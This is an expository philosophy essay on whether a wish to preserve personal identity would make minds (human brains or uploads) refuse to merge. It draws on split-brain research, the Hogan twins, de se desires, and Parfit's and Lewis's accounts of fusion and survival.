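# The wish to preserve personal identity as a barrier to merging minds, and whether merging only copies removes it

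## What it means to merge minds

Mind merging is the joining of two or more separate minds. No technology for it exists. Philosophers have long used imagined cases of it to test theories of what makes someone the same person over time. In a smaller and more recent literature, researchers consider whether brain implants or computer simulation could make it possible, and whether anyone should want it. Even if the engineering worked perfectly, a mind might refuse to merge because it wants to keep existing as itself and believes merging would end that. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes this obstacle and suggests two ways around it. A mind could let one copy of itself merge while another survives, or it could copy only part of itself and leave out its preferences.

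They call merging "coalescence". They imagine connections between brains that work like the connections inside each brain, so that whatever one mind can consciously recall, the others eventually can too. Even with shared memories, the merged mind could have one conscious thought process or several, depending on how the connections work. In full merging, only one mind remains, with a single stream of thought and access to all the memories.

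### A split brain in reverse

The idea of merging minds starts from surgery that separates the brain's two hemispheres. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres through which the hemispheres mainly communicate. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what can follow. The word "hot" appears to the left of the point where the patient is looking, so only the right hemisphere receives it, and "dog" appears to the right, so only the left hemisphere receives it. The left hemisphere controls speech, and the patient reports seeing "dog". Asked to draw with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, the patient draws a fire, but never reports a hot dog.

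Sotala and Valpola take such results to mean that cutting the fibres leaves two conscious minds in one head. They argue that connecting two brains with a similar number of fibres should therefore turn two minds into one. Removing the connections might bring back two minds, neither with access to what the other knows.

It is uncertain whether cutting the corpus callosum divides one mind into two. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Split-Brain* and found that patients feel unchanged after the operation and behave normally in company. They can also report, in words or with either hand, whether and where a light flashed anywhere in their field of vision, which should be impossible if two isolated minds each saw only half of it. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a split brain has one consciousness or two. *Visual integration across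 fixation* (2023) reports later experiments on one patient that favour a single conscious mind in which only the automatic processing is divided. If that is right, something other than the corpus callosum can keep a mind unified, and an artificial callosum between two people might not be enough to merge their minds.

It is also unclear how many fibres two hemispheres need to work as one mind. Bekir and colleagues tested four patients whose corpus callosum had been cut. Three had none of it intact, while the fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre at the back. The researchers expected BT's hemispheres to share only visual information, but he performed on every test, including those of touch and language, as if the whole structure were intact. The other three showed the usual disconnection. So a small fraction of the normal fibres can be enough. But BT's hemispheres had grown up together,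 unlike two strangers' brains, and they had almost six years to reorganise between the operation and the first test.

Sotala and Valpola describe three routes to merging. The first is a direct link, with electrodes joining one brain to another much as the corpus callosum joins the hemispheres. The second is an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that a brain would gradually learn to use as part of itself. It could then connect to other people's exocortices. The third is full uploading, which means moving human minds into software and then adding connections between them.

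None of the three exists. Sotala and Valpola thought merging would probably need millions of connections, but the implants available in 2012 had between sixteen and about a hundred electrodes. Links between human brains have so far carried very little information. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which two people watching a Tetris-like game sent a third person their decisions about rotating the blocks. The third person could not see the screen and received the decisions as magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex.

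### Degrees of merging

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, measures how far minds have merged along two dimensions. Rational unity is the degree to which a group works as one agent, with common beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Phenomenological unity is the degree to which its members have the same experiences, such as seeing, hearing or feeling the same thing. Rational unity doesn't require phenomenological unity. Couples and companies already have some rational unity, sometimes a good deal, but phenomenological unity between people is much rarer. Both increase with the time members spend in the unified state and with how much they share while in it.

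A similar distinction applies inside a single mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) distinguishes access unity from phenomenal unity. Conscious states have access unity when the same systems for speech and reasoning can use their contents, and phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to have those states together. Shared memories would therefore not by themselves show that merging had formed a single stream of experience.

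Zohny and Savulescu place relationships on a scale. "Connected companions", at the bottom, are an ordinary modern couple who text and call each other constantly. A "harmonized pair", in the middle, use a brain-to-brain interface to pass some thoughts and emotions directly, but they keep separate identities and can control the link. A "singular duo", at the top, are two people whose psychologies have blended into a new one. A pair's place on the scale depends partly on how much voluntary control each partner keeps, whether either needs the other's brain to recall a memory, and whether they think of themselves as one or two. The wish to preserve one's identity matters most at the top. Someone could refuse to become half of a singular duo and still be happy in a harmonized pair.

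There may be no clear line between the two, though. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) discuss the philosopher Luke Roelofs's thought experiment in which someone joins two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until a single subject remains. If the number of subjects went from two to one at a precise moment, one tiny physical change would have made an enormous difference. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find that implausible and conclude that at some stage the number of subjects may be neither determinately one nor determinately two. They acknowledge that integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, always yields a whole number, but they count this against the theory. If they are right, a mind that agrees to merge only a little may find no obvious place to stop before it loses itself.

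Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in 2006 and joined at the head, are the nearest thing to a natural case of merged minds. A thin band of tissue links their brains at the thalamus, a relay for signals from most of the senses. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects observers' reports about the twins. According to these reports, Tatiana can describe what is in front of Krista's eyes while her own are covered. Each twin can feel where the other is touched and can move one of the other's limbs. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads, but no one has tested this.

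Yet the twins have different tastes (Krista tries to stop Tatiana eating ketchup), they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. When Tatiana hurt herself sledging, Krista said that she had felt it but that it had not hurt. Cochrane concludes that they are most likely two subjects who share some of their experiences. He relies partly on a general argument that the brain produces conscious content locally, because the twins' behaviour alone would fit other explanations. The observations come mostly from television documentaries and newspapers, since no one has published a thorough first-hand scientific study. The twins' brains have never been apart, so strictly speaking nothing has merged, but their case suggests that a link between brains can carry a great deal without making two people into one.

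### Why anyone would merge

The most obvious reason to merge minds is to combine their knowledge. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist and a physicist whose fields are connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. The two could explain their work to each other, but they would first have to suspect that doing so was worth the time. A mind with both sets of memories could notice the connection without that step.

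Merging could also solve a problem of trust. People who work together for a common goal usually have other goals as well, so each has a reason to do less than a full share and hope the others make up for it. Two minds that merged would no longer have separate interests. Even minds with different goals might merge as a kind of treaty, each accepting the other's aims in exchange for having its own promoted, and neither could break the agreement after merging. Sotala and Valpola give the example of one mind devoted to Finland's economic interests and another devoted to Sweden's.

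These benefits require different amounts of merging. One mind can receive another's memories and keep its own distinctive thought processes, which Sotala and Valpola treat as a special case of coalescence. Much of the gain in knowledge might therefore be available without full merging. But the gain in trust seems to depend on leaving no separate party who could defect, and a mind attached to its own identity would object to that.

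### Copies, continuity and identity

An upload is a hypothetical human mind running as software, so someone could copy it. The original is the mind that existed before the copying and continues after it, and the copy is the new mind made from it.

Whether the copy is "the same" as the original depends on which of two senses of "the same" is meant. Things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. Two newly minted coins may be qualitatively identical, but they are numerically distinct. A coin worn by fifty years of use is numerically identical to the coin that left the mint, although it looks different. At the moment of copying, an upload and its copy would be qualitatively identical but numerically distinct.

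People change a great deal over their lives, and many philosophers have looked to psychology for what makes someone the same person throughout. Zohny and Savulescu use two concepts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links between a mind at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention carried through or a lasting character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being eight, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being thirty, and so on back to childhood. She is therefore psychologically continuous with the child despite having almost no direct connection to her.

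In an ordinary life these chains run in a single line. They branch in fission, when one person divides into two, and join in fusion, when two people become one. Copying an upload would be a kind of fission, since both the original and the copy would be continuous with the earlier mind. Full merging would be fusion. In 1971 Parfit described a surgical version, in which half of one person's brain and half of another's end up together in a new body. He wondered whether one person's opinions would dominate or the result would be a compromise, but, as Cochrane notes, he assumed that a single mind would result. Whether the two earlier people would survive in that mind is disputed.

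### The refusal and the two ways round it

Sotala and Valpola list several barriers to merging, including technical failure, conflicting values, privacy and lack of trust. Section 4.3 of their paper, "Preferences opposed to coalescence", covers the barrier that concerns identity. This barrier differs from conflicting values because both minds may have the same preference, which is to preserve their own identity. Shared preferences are normally a reason to merge, but this one keeps minds apart.

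Sotala and Valpola give the example of two minds that each want to preserve their personal identity, a wish that can be called an identity-preserving preference. They write that the minds will refuse to merge if they think merging would mean losing that identity. The refusal therefore depends both on this wish and on a belief about what merging would do.

They then point out that a mind with such a preference might still agree to be copied and let the copies merge with another mind. They acknowledge that the copies will probably refuse as well if the preference comes from a strong sense of self-preservation. But they also think that a mind might only want at least one bearer of its identity to survive, whichever one that is. A copy with this preference might object much less to merging, because another mind would still preserve its identity. Another option is to copy only part of the mind,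 provided that this is possible without its preferences carrying over.

Section 4.3 consists of only two short paragraphs, which state possibilities without arguing for them. Sotala and Valpola do not define personal identity there, or explain how a mind would come to have the abstract preference when self-preservation is the more familiar one. They also do not show that anyone could separate a mind's memories from its preferences, which they list in their conclusion as an open question.

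## The wish to preserve one's identity, and why it leads to refusal

A mind that wants to preserve its identity would not accept a replacement for itself, however similar or admirable. People might also refuse to merge because they want to protect their values, privacy or separateness. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would remove each objection.

Suppose a mind called Albert worries that merging with another, Bob, would change his values. Sotala and Valpola describe two minds that both want to promote communism. After merging, they study the subject further and find that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. Even minds with the same core values might develop new values through merging that neither had foreseen. If this is what bothers Albert, good evidence that the merged mind would keep his values should satisfy him, whether or not he would still exist.

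He may care about privacy because he is ashamed of some of his thoughts, or because he knows secrets that other people have trusted him with. A filter that kept those memories from Bob would deal with that. If he cares about separateness, he might dislike the merger even if he were sure of surviving it, because he wants a mental life that he shares with nobody.

If Albert wants to preserve his identity, he has a different objection. A filter or a guarantee about his values does nothing for him if he will no longer exist. But if he became convinced that he would survive, this objection would disappear, even if the others remained.

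### Survival as an end and as a means

People can also want to survive for different reasons. Bob may want to stay alive because he is raising a daughter, so his survival is a means to her welfare. Albert may want to go on living even if someone else were certain to do everything he wants done. He then values survival for its own sake.

Asking what people want for worlds in which they don't exist can help separate these motives. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, argues that many ordinary desires extend to such worlds. He would much rather his parents had lived happily together without children than been kidnapped and tortured to death six months before his conception, although he would never exist in either case. Two people may both be glad that the Axis powers lost the Second World War, one because they hate dictatorship and the other only because an Axis victory would have prevented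 their own birth. Only the first cares how the war ends in a world without them.

The same test works for merging. Bob can imagine a merged mind that has all his memories of his daughter and all his devotion to her. If he wanted to survive only for her sake, he would have little to object to. He might welcome the merger, since a mind with two people's knowledge could be the better parent. He would have to trust that the devotion would last, but that is a worry about values. Albert would still refuse. Most people probably want to survive for both kinds of reason, so a merger that took care of all their projects would weaken their resistance but not end it.

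### A wish that needs the word "I"

Albert's wish that he himself continue differs from a friend's wish that Albert continue. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry explains this kind of difference with a story about beliefs. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but Perry never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

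Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and was about him, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No name or description can replace "I" in the explanation of why he stopped. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have looked in his cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In another version of the story, Perry sees himself in a mirror and mistakes the reflection for someone else. He correctly thinks "he is making a mess", but walks faster instead of stopping.

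Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the point to desires. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Both like their world as it is, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting the world to be any different. Lewis concludes that the god wants to have a certain property himself, and calls such desires *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

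The wish that makes a mind refuse to merge can be called a self-directed preference, "I must continue". Suppose Albert lost his memory and no longer knew his own name. He would pull back from a merger he thought would end him if he wished that he himself continue, but not if he wished only that Albert continue, because he wouldn't know that he was Albert.

Philosophers still dispute whether words like "I" are indispensable in the way Perry thinks. Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some are. The refusal to merge doesn't depend on who is right because, as Nolan points out, believing "I will have painful surgery" motivates a person differently from believing that some named patient will, however one describes the content of these attitudes.

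### From the wish to the refusal

The refusal follows from three premises:

1. The mind wants to continue as itself.
2. It believes that full merging would end it.
3. It judges that no benefit it expects from merging outweighs that loss.

Sotala and Valpola state only the first two premises before concluding that a mind would refuse to merge, but they also need the third, because a mind could accept the first two and still agree to merge. People sometimes give up their lives for something they value more. Danaher and Petersen, who defend merging, accept that joining a group mind might dissolve a person's individuality, and they say that consenting to this would then be something like consenting to euthanasia or suicide. They argue that if someone can rationally choose death for the sake of a much greater good, someone can rationally choose this too. They add that the comparison is imperfect,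 because parts of the person, including some of their capacity for experience, would live on in the group.

The second premise is about what the mind believes, and the belief may be false. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether two minds that merge fully have died to make a new one, and whether forcing them to merge would be equivalent to murder. Albert could wrongly think merging would end him and give up its benefits for nothing, or he could wrongly think he would survive and agree to a merge that ends him despite his wish to live. Since the belief and the wish are separate, an argument in metaphysics could change his decision without weakening that wish.

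Albert could not settle the matter by asking someone who had already merged. Sotala and Valpola expect that the merged mind, "Albob", may well feel like both Albert and Bob, because it remembers doing what each of them did. But feeling like someone does not prove that you are that person. Lewis discusses Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's state of mind may match Hume's in every way that matters to this belief, but only Hume's belief is true. Albob has a much better claim to be Albert than Heimson has to be Hume, since its memories come from Albert's life, but a new person with those memories would be just as convinced of being Albert.

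### Why it does not help that both minds want to survive

Suppose Albert and Bob both want to protect the same landmark. If they merge, the merged mind can keep protecting it, and both get what they wanted even if neither still exists. But suppose each wants to survive. Both would say "I must continue", but Albert's wish is fulfilled only if Albert continues, and Bob's only if Bob does.

Nolan illustrates this with two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in identical hospital wards. They learn that D faces hours of painful surgery and that E will probably recover smoothly, but neither knows which patient he is. Each hopes that he is not D. In a sense they have the same desire, but E gets what he wants and D does not. If they learned instead that D was about to die, each would wish that he himself would survive, and again only E would get his wish.

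Turner's *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* distinguishes between desires that represent the world as if "from nowhere" and desires that represent it from the perspective of the person who has them. The wish to protect a landmark can be of the first kind, so it makes no difference who holds it or carries it out. The wish to survive is of the second kind.

Albert and Bob can both get what they want by staying apart, so they refuse to merge but have no reason to fight. They also have nothing to bargain with. The treaty between a mind devoted to Finland's economy and one devoted to Sweden's works because the merged mind can pursue both aims after the original minds have gone. But a successor can fulfil Albert's wish to continue only if it is Albert. If it is not, it might inherit the wish and feel it as strongly as he did, but it would be trying to preserve itself, not him. A more abstract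 wish, that at least one mind with Albert's identity continue, would leave more room for agreement.

### How small a risk is enough

So far the argument has treated the second premise as a firm belief. A mind that was merely unsure whether it would survive might refuse as well. Suppose merging is worth 30 to Albert if he survives it, on whatever scale he uses to compare outcomes, and that ceasing to exist would cost him 1,000. Staying as he is counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that merging would end him, its expected value is

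30 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 30 − 1,030*p*.

This is positive only while *p* is below 30/1,030, or about 2.9%. If Albert has a 1% chance of ending, merging is worth 19.7 and he should agree. If the chance is 10%, merging is worth −73 and he should refuse, even though he thinks he would very probably survive.

The numbers are invented, but any mind that values its survival far more than the gains from merging will have a low threshold. For a benefit *B* and a loss *L*, the threshold is *B*/(*B* + *L*), so doubling the benefit to 60 raises it only to about 5.7%. Albert therefore needs only a modest doubt to refuse, which makes the barrier higher than Sotala and Valpola's wording suggests. With the original benefit of 30, he would have to be more than 97% confident that the merged mind would be him before he agreed, and few people who have looked into theories of personal identity could be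 that sure of any one of them.

The calculation assumes that the benefit is lost if Albert ceases to exist. That is reasonable for pleasures he hopes to enjoy himself, but not for the selfless desires that Nolan describes. If merging would cure a disease he cares about, the cure is worth something to him whether or not he survives. If a benefit of 30 arrives either way, the threshold rises only slightly, to 3%, but such a benefit of 1,200 would make merging worthwhile even if he were certain to cease existing.

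It also assumes that Albert is safe if he stays as he is. If he were ill and had a 50% chance of dying soon without the merger, staying apart would have an expected value of −500, and he should agree to merge if the chance that merging would end his existence was below about 51%. Danaher and Petersen suggest that joining a larger mind might be a practical route to a much longer life, since companies already outlive their founders. The wish to survive could therefore be a reason for someone near death to merge, but only if there is some real chance that the person would survive as part of the larger mind. The comparison with companies doesn't show that there is, because the founder still dies even if the company continues.

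Some minds might want to survive so much that no benefit could compensate for any additional risk. Such a mind would refuse to merge if merging had even a one-in-a-billion chance of ending it, provided that staying apart was safer. But it would also have to refuse an unnecessary car journey, or a swim in the sea, whenever staying at home was even slightly safer. Hardly anyone lives like this. People who say they value their lives above everything still accept small risks for small pleasures, so their preference for survival is strong but can be outweighed. They could rationally merge if they were confident enough of surviving and had enough to gain.

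In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance their brains with AI may unknowingly end their lives, because theories of personal identity disagree about which changes a person can survive. She thinks people need to understand those theories before deciding whether to enhance themselves. Her article is about merging with AI, not with another person.

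### Whether the preference deserves to be kept

Perhaps minds should care less about continuing as themselves. Danaher and Petersen challenge individualism, the moral outlook on which individuals matter most, though they do not discuss the identity-preserving preference itself. They imagine a collective like the Borg, the hive mind in *Star Trek* that absorbs whole civilisations, except that theirs lets each person choose whether to join. Most people in Western societies would be horrified, but Danaher and Petersen think this horror should count for less than it seems to.

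Their first argument is that people should be open to alternatives to individualism because moral views change. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have supported slavery and colonialism, and thought that women should not have the same legal rights as men. Very few people openly defend those views now. If moral norms can change that much, people should be open to the possibility that their present norms are wrong too, including individualism, which is fairly recent and local. The ancient Greeks before Socrates put the family and the state before the individual, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self at all.

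But the fact that values change is no reason to welcome the next change. The abolition of slavery is a persuasive example because it was an improvement, and people judge that by the values they hold. Other changes have been for the worse. History gives Albert a reason to re-examine his attachment to his own identity, but he may then reasonably decide to keep it.

Danaher and Petersen accept much of this. They call the argument from change a warm-up, not a proof that merging is desirable, and they agree that without some standards nobody could judge the alternatives. They then argue from things people already value. Closer minds, they say, would make deeper intimacy possible, solve harder problems and be less partial. Parfit wrote that he had felt imprisoned in himself until he stopped believing that his existence was a deep fact over and above his body and his connected mental states. Danaher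 and Petersen also argue that a group could lead a meaningful life, since the main secular theories of meaning don't require that a single individual feel the satisfaction or do the good. They describe how people might merge gradually, moving from texting to sending thoughts directly, and then to letting a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. People could approve of each stage by the values they held at the time and still reach a result that would shock them today.

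These arguments are stronger as reasons to move closer to other minds than as reasons to cease existing. Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that intimacy needs two separate people. They reply that looser group minds would preserve some individuality, and that the idea of intimacy doesn't rule out removing the last barrier. The first reply is fair, but it concerns a merger that a mind that wants to preserve its identity could accept anyway. The second is hard to believe, because once Albert and Bob have become one mind, neither has anyone to be close to. Even if people might approve of each small step, that doesn't give Albert a reason now to want the last one. If he learned that the early steps would gradually make him stop caring whether he survived, he might take that as a reason not to start.

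Other philosophers doubt that people could give up individualism even if they wanted to. Danaher and Petersen discuss two of them. Christine Korsgaard argues that each of us has one body and many competing motives, and must settle on a single course of action, so we have to think of ourselves as unified agents whatever metaphysics says. Tim Christie argues that humans are physically separate organisms, unlike the bees in a hive, and that morality has to fit this fact. Danaher and Petersen make four replies:

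- Human culture already resembles a hive, because people contribute to results that nobody fully understands.
- Some people feel no such attachment to a lasting self. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes his life as a succession of short-lived selves with little connecting them but a body.
- Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on present technology, and merging would be a new technology.
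- A group mind could itself be an individual, only a larger one, so much of what people value in individuality would pass to it.

The point about technology is decisive against Korsgaard and Christie, since a need that comes from having separate bodies and brains would no longer apply to minds that could join theirs together. Strawson's report suggests that not every mind would accept the first premise of the refusal argument, although someone with little sense of a lasting self can still want not to die. The reply about larger individuals does not help Albert, because he wants to exist after the merger himself, and it is not enough for him that some individual will.

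Most of this debate is about individualism, but the wish to survive does not depend on it. Someone who puts family and state before the individual can still want to live. A moral outlook such as individualism can be mistaken, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a wish to go on living to be mistaken. Parfit comes closest to challenging the wish itself, because he argues that what people want to preserve is less important than they think.

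Danaher and Petersen think no one should override this preference. They insist on consent, at least while people still live largely as individuals, and they reject the comparison with selling oneself into slavery, since a slave keeps a sense of self and loses only freedom. They also advise people to try moderate forms of merging before taking any irreversible step. A trial would show people what a close connection feels like and whether they like it. But it would not tell Albert whether he could survive full merging, because the trial is safe only if it stops before the point where he might cease to exist.

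## Whether merging ends the people who merge

Albert and Bob each refuse to merge because each believes that the merged mind, Albob, would not be him. Yet Albob would remember both Albert's and Bob's first days at school as its own, which is as good a reason to say that it is Albert as to say that it is Bob.

The two statements cannot both be true if they are about numerical identity. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so if Albert is Albob and Bob is Albob, then Albert is Bob. But Albert and Bob were plainly two people before they merged, since one could be asleep while the other was at work. If Albob has as much of Albert as of Bob, it is hard to see why only one of the statements should be false.

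The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2018), in *Causation and memory theories of personal identity*, lists four things that might happen when two people merge:

- One of them continues and the other does not, though nobody knows which.
- They were one person all along, wholly present in two places at once.
- They were one person all along, half in one place and half in the other.
- Both cease to exist, and a new person begins.

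Someone who believes in souls could accept that only one of them continues, since Albert's soul might pass into Albob without leaving any sign. But as Pruss points out, this requires a fact about identity deeper than any fact about memories, brains or bodies. The two options on which Albert and Bob were always one person are worse, because whether they are two people today would depend on whether they merge next year. And if they chose to merge, they would make it true that they had always been one person, and that person would exist because of his own decision.

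The remaining option is that both people cease to exist. Pruss thinks this may suit people who believe that a person is a brain or a body, but not people who believe that memory makes someone the same person over time. He argues that if joining two streams of memory ends a person, dividing one stream should too. Suppose a surgeon backs up an unconscious patient's brain on a hard drive, and a thief steals the drive and loads the data into a blank brain grown in a laboratory. On that view, the thief would have killed the patient without affecting the patient in any way.

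Nichole Smith, a reader of Pruss's post, proposed giving up the principle that causes the problem. If John commits a murder and then merges with the innocent Mark, people will still want to blame someone, and she thinks they can say that the merged person is John without saying that John was Mark. The example suggests that responsibility can survive a merger. But if a relation can link both John and Mark to the merged person without making them the same as each other, it is not identity, and a different name would be clearer.

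### Continuity that joins another life

Psychological continuity is a relation of this kind, because both Albert and Bob can be continuous with Albob. To make it a criterion of identity, Parfit (1971) added a condition in *Personal Identity*. Two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else who lives at the same time as one of them is psychologically continuous with the other. Albert is continuous with Albob, but so is Bob, who lived at the same time as Albert, so the condition fails for both men. Parfit offered this test only as sufficient for identity, but if it is also necessary, neither man survives.

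The condition has an odd result when Bob's contribution varies. Consider a series of possible mergers in which Albert always passes on the same memories and traits, while Bob passes on a little more each time. If Bob contributes only a few memories, Albob is not continuous with him, and Albert survives. Further along the series, one more of Bob's memories makes Albob continuous with Bob as well, and Albert ceases to exist, although he has passed on just as much as before. Parfit borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's principle that nobody should assert an important judgement in one case and deny it in another unless the grounds differ in some important way. One extra memory of Bob's is not an important difference to Albert. Even if the criterion is right about identity, Albert has little reason to fear that extra memory as he would fear death.

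David Lewis found a way to say that both men survive without saying that they are the same man. In *Survival and Identity*, a person is made of person-stages, which are short stretches of a person's life. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, compares a person to a train. Just as a train is the longest run of carriages coupled together, a person is the largest collection of stages that are all psychologically continuous and connected with one another. Albert's childhood and Bob's are each connected in this way to Albob's stages but not to each other, so there are two collections, and therefore two persons, who share all their stages after the merger. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, likens persons who share stages to roads that overlap for part of their length. Albert and Bob would be two roads that join, with both routes sharing one road surface after the junction.

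If Lewis is right, the belief behind Albert's refusal is false. Most of the well-known difficulties with Lewis's account concern people who divide, and they are less serious for merging. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit objects that when a person divides, the later stages that continue someone's psychology may belong to the wrong person. Albert does not face this problem before a merger, since every future stage continuous with him is a stage of his own life. The problem arises only when Albob looks back, because Albob is also continuous with Bob's childhood, which was never part of Albert's life.

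The philosopher Mark Johnston (2024) raises another objection in *Surviving Death, Again*. He argues that how many people exist at a given time should not depend on what happens later, as it does on Lewis's account when someone is going to divide. Merging alone does not raise this problem, because Albert and Bob are two people beforehand whether or not they ever merge. But suppose that years later Albob divides into two minds, Left and Right, each with everything Albob had. On Lewis's account there are then four persons, one for each path through Albob: Albert-to-Left, Albert-to-Right, Bob-to-Left and Bob-to-Right. Two persons would have shared Albert's childhood because of a division decades later, so Johnston's objection would apply.

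On Lewis's definition, Albob is not a person, because the shared stretch is only a part of two larger collections of stages. The only people are Albert and Bob, who live the same life after the merger. But merging limits what they can want, because Lewis accepts that a shared stage cannot want one thing for one of its owners and something else for the other. Albert can wish for his own survival before the merger. He survives it, but every wish he has afterwards is equally Bob's.

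### Bodies and brains

Other philosophers think that survival depends on the body, or on enough of the brain. Parfit describes one version, the Physical Criterion, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but does not endorse it. On this criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier person only if enough of the earlier person's brain still exists and is now the later person's brain, and this continuity has not branched. Peter van Inwagen, whose view Johnston discusses, holds that people are their living bodies.

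On views like these, the method of merging matters more than how thoroughly the minds blend. If a cable joined Albert's brain to Bob's, two living bodies would remain, and anyone who thinks that people are their bodies should say that both men survive, even if they now share one stream of thought. It is less clear what the Physical Criterion implies in this case. If Albob's brain is the whole linked system, it contains enough of both brains, so the rule against branching implies that neither man is Albob. If two human bodies instead grew into one, as in a case of Parfit's, it would be hard to say that either body had continued.

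Uploads have no living bodies. People who accept the Physical Criterion think that teletransportation kills the person, because the machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. They should think the same of any uploading that replaces the brain with software. On their view, merging two uploads could not end Albert, because he would already have died when he was uploaded.

However, keeping the body alive may not give Albert what he wants. Johnston suggests that people who care about surviving want both to exist in the future and to have a life then that is an intelligible and worthy development of their present one. A man whose body goes on eating and sleeping while a joint mind runs it has the first, but perhaps not the second.

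If surgeons could later remove the cable and restore two separate minds, merging might interrupt a life without ending it. Parfit describes a gold watch that lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view, no watch existed during that month, but the watch he got back was still the one he had been given as a boy. Albert might likewise stop existing while merged and exist again afterwards. The comparison works only if his parts can be told from Bob's when the two are separated. That is easy while there are two brains, but it may be impossible after the brains have spent years reorganising around each other, or in software that never kept the two minds apart.

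### Parfit's fusion case

Parfit's 1971 paper contains the fullest discussion of merging in this literature. It begins with a thought experiment in which he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind, works on a different calculation with each half, and then reunites it to write out the better answer. After the halves rejoin, he seems to remember working through each calculation without being aware of the other. If we can imagine this, we can also imagine a mind that remembers two separate pasts.

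If only Albert can remember Albert's life, then saying that Albob remembers it already implies that Albob is Albert. To avoid assuming this, Parfit uses the term "q-memory", short for quasi-memory. A person q-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, someone really had it, and the apparent memory depends on it in the way that ordinary memories depend on past experiences. Ordinary memories are q-memories of one's own experiences. Albob would q-remember both lives, and might have to work out whose experience a particular memory came from.

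In the fusion case, two people fall unconscious, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up. This person can keep all the q-memories of both. Characters and desires are harder to combine, though some are compatible. In Parfit's example, he likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, and he is about to fuse with someone who likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The resulting person will have both tastes and plan both trips. But Parfit also hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other person loves red hair and always votes Conservative. Opposed desires of equal strength cancel out, so the resulting person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter. If one desire is stronger, it survives in a weaker form. Parfit thinks people might be able to predict all of this.

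He then asks whether people facing such a fusion should regard it as death. He admits that this would be less absurd than regarding division as death, because the person who results from a fusion is not wholly like either of the original people. But he argues that fusion changes some of a person's characteristics and desires, as do treatments that many people welcome, and that only the very self-satisfied would think of such changes as death. He also compares fusion to marriage. People about to fuse have as much control over what the resulting person will do as people about to marry have over what the couple will do. They can choose their partner just as carefully, and perhaps use "trial fusion" to check that their characters and intentions are compatible.

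Parfit concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and infers that what matters in survival can have degrees. This does not quite follow from the case alone, because an unclear case might have a definite answer that nobody knows, just as a coin under a cup is definitely heads or tails. Parfit also needs the claim that what people care about in survival consists of memories, intentions and traits, all of which can be kept in part.

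He also describes beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each lives for only half a year, so the word "I" is less useful to them than to humans. They would do better to speak of "my past selves" and "my future selves", and to treat these as closer or more distant depending on how strongly memory, character and intention connect them to the present self. After enough seasons, everyone alive might be descended from everyone alive at some earlier date. Such beings would have no reason to dread autumn as the end of everything they cared about. But unlike Albert, they have never known a lasting life, so their calm is weak evidence about how he should feel.

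### The case for still calling it death

Someone who thinks fusion is death can say that both of Parfit's comparisons assume what they are meant to show. A man who takes a drug to become less anxious still exists afterwards, and nobody doubts which person the treatment changed, because there was only one candidate. With Albob there are two candidates, and the question is whether either of them still exists. When two people marry, both still exist afterwards.

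Control over the future is not survival either, though Parfit means more direct control than a dead person has through a will. If Albert forms an intention, Albob will wake up with it, and no one has to persuade or pay Albob to carry it out. But if Bob forms a contrary intention, the two may cancel each other out.

This side has a better argument, which doesn't apply to division. Parfit argues that dividing is as good as surviving because the relation to each resulting person is the same as in ordinary survival, and only the number of people differs. Fusion changes more than the number. Albob will lack some of Albert's convictions and will have loves and loyalties that Albert never had. If Albert has given thirty years to the Labour Party, a floating voter with his memories may seem to him more like a stranger than a later self.

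This argument has little force when the partners are already alike. Two lifelong socialists with similar temperaments, for example, would lose little by fusing. The argument also shows only that fusion is worse than ordinary survival, since a conversion or a long illness can change a person as much, and few people call those deaths. To show that fusion is as bad as death even for well-matched partners, one has to hold that identity is something beyond memory, character and the brain, and that Albob lacks it.

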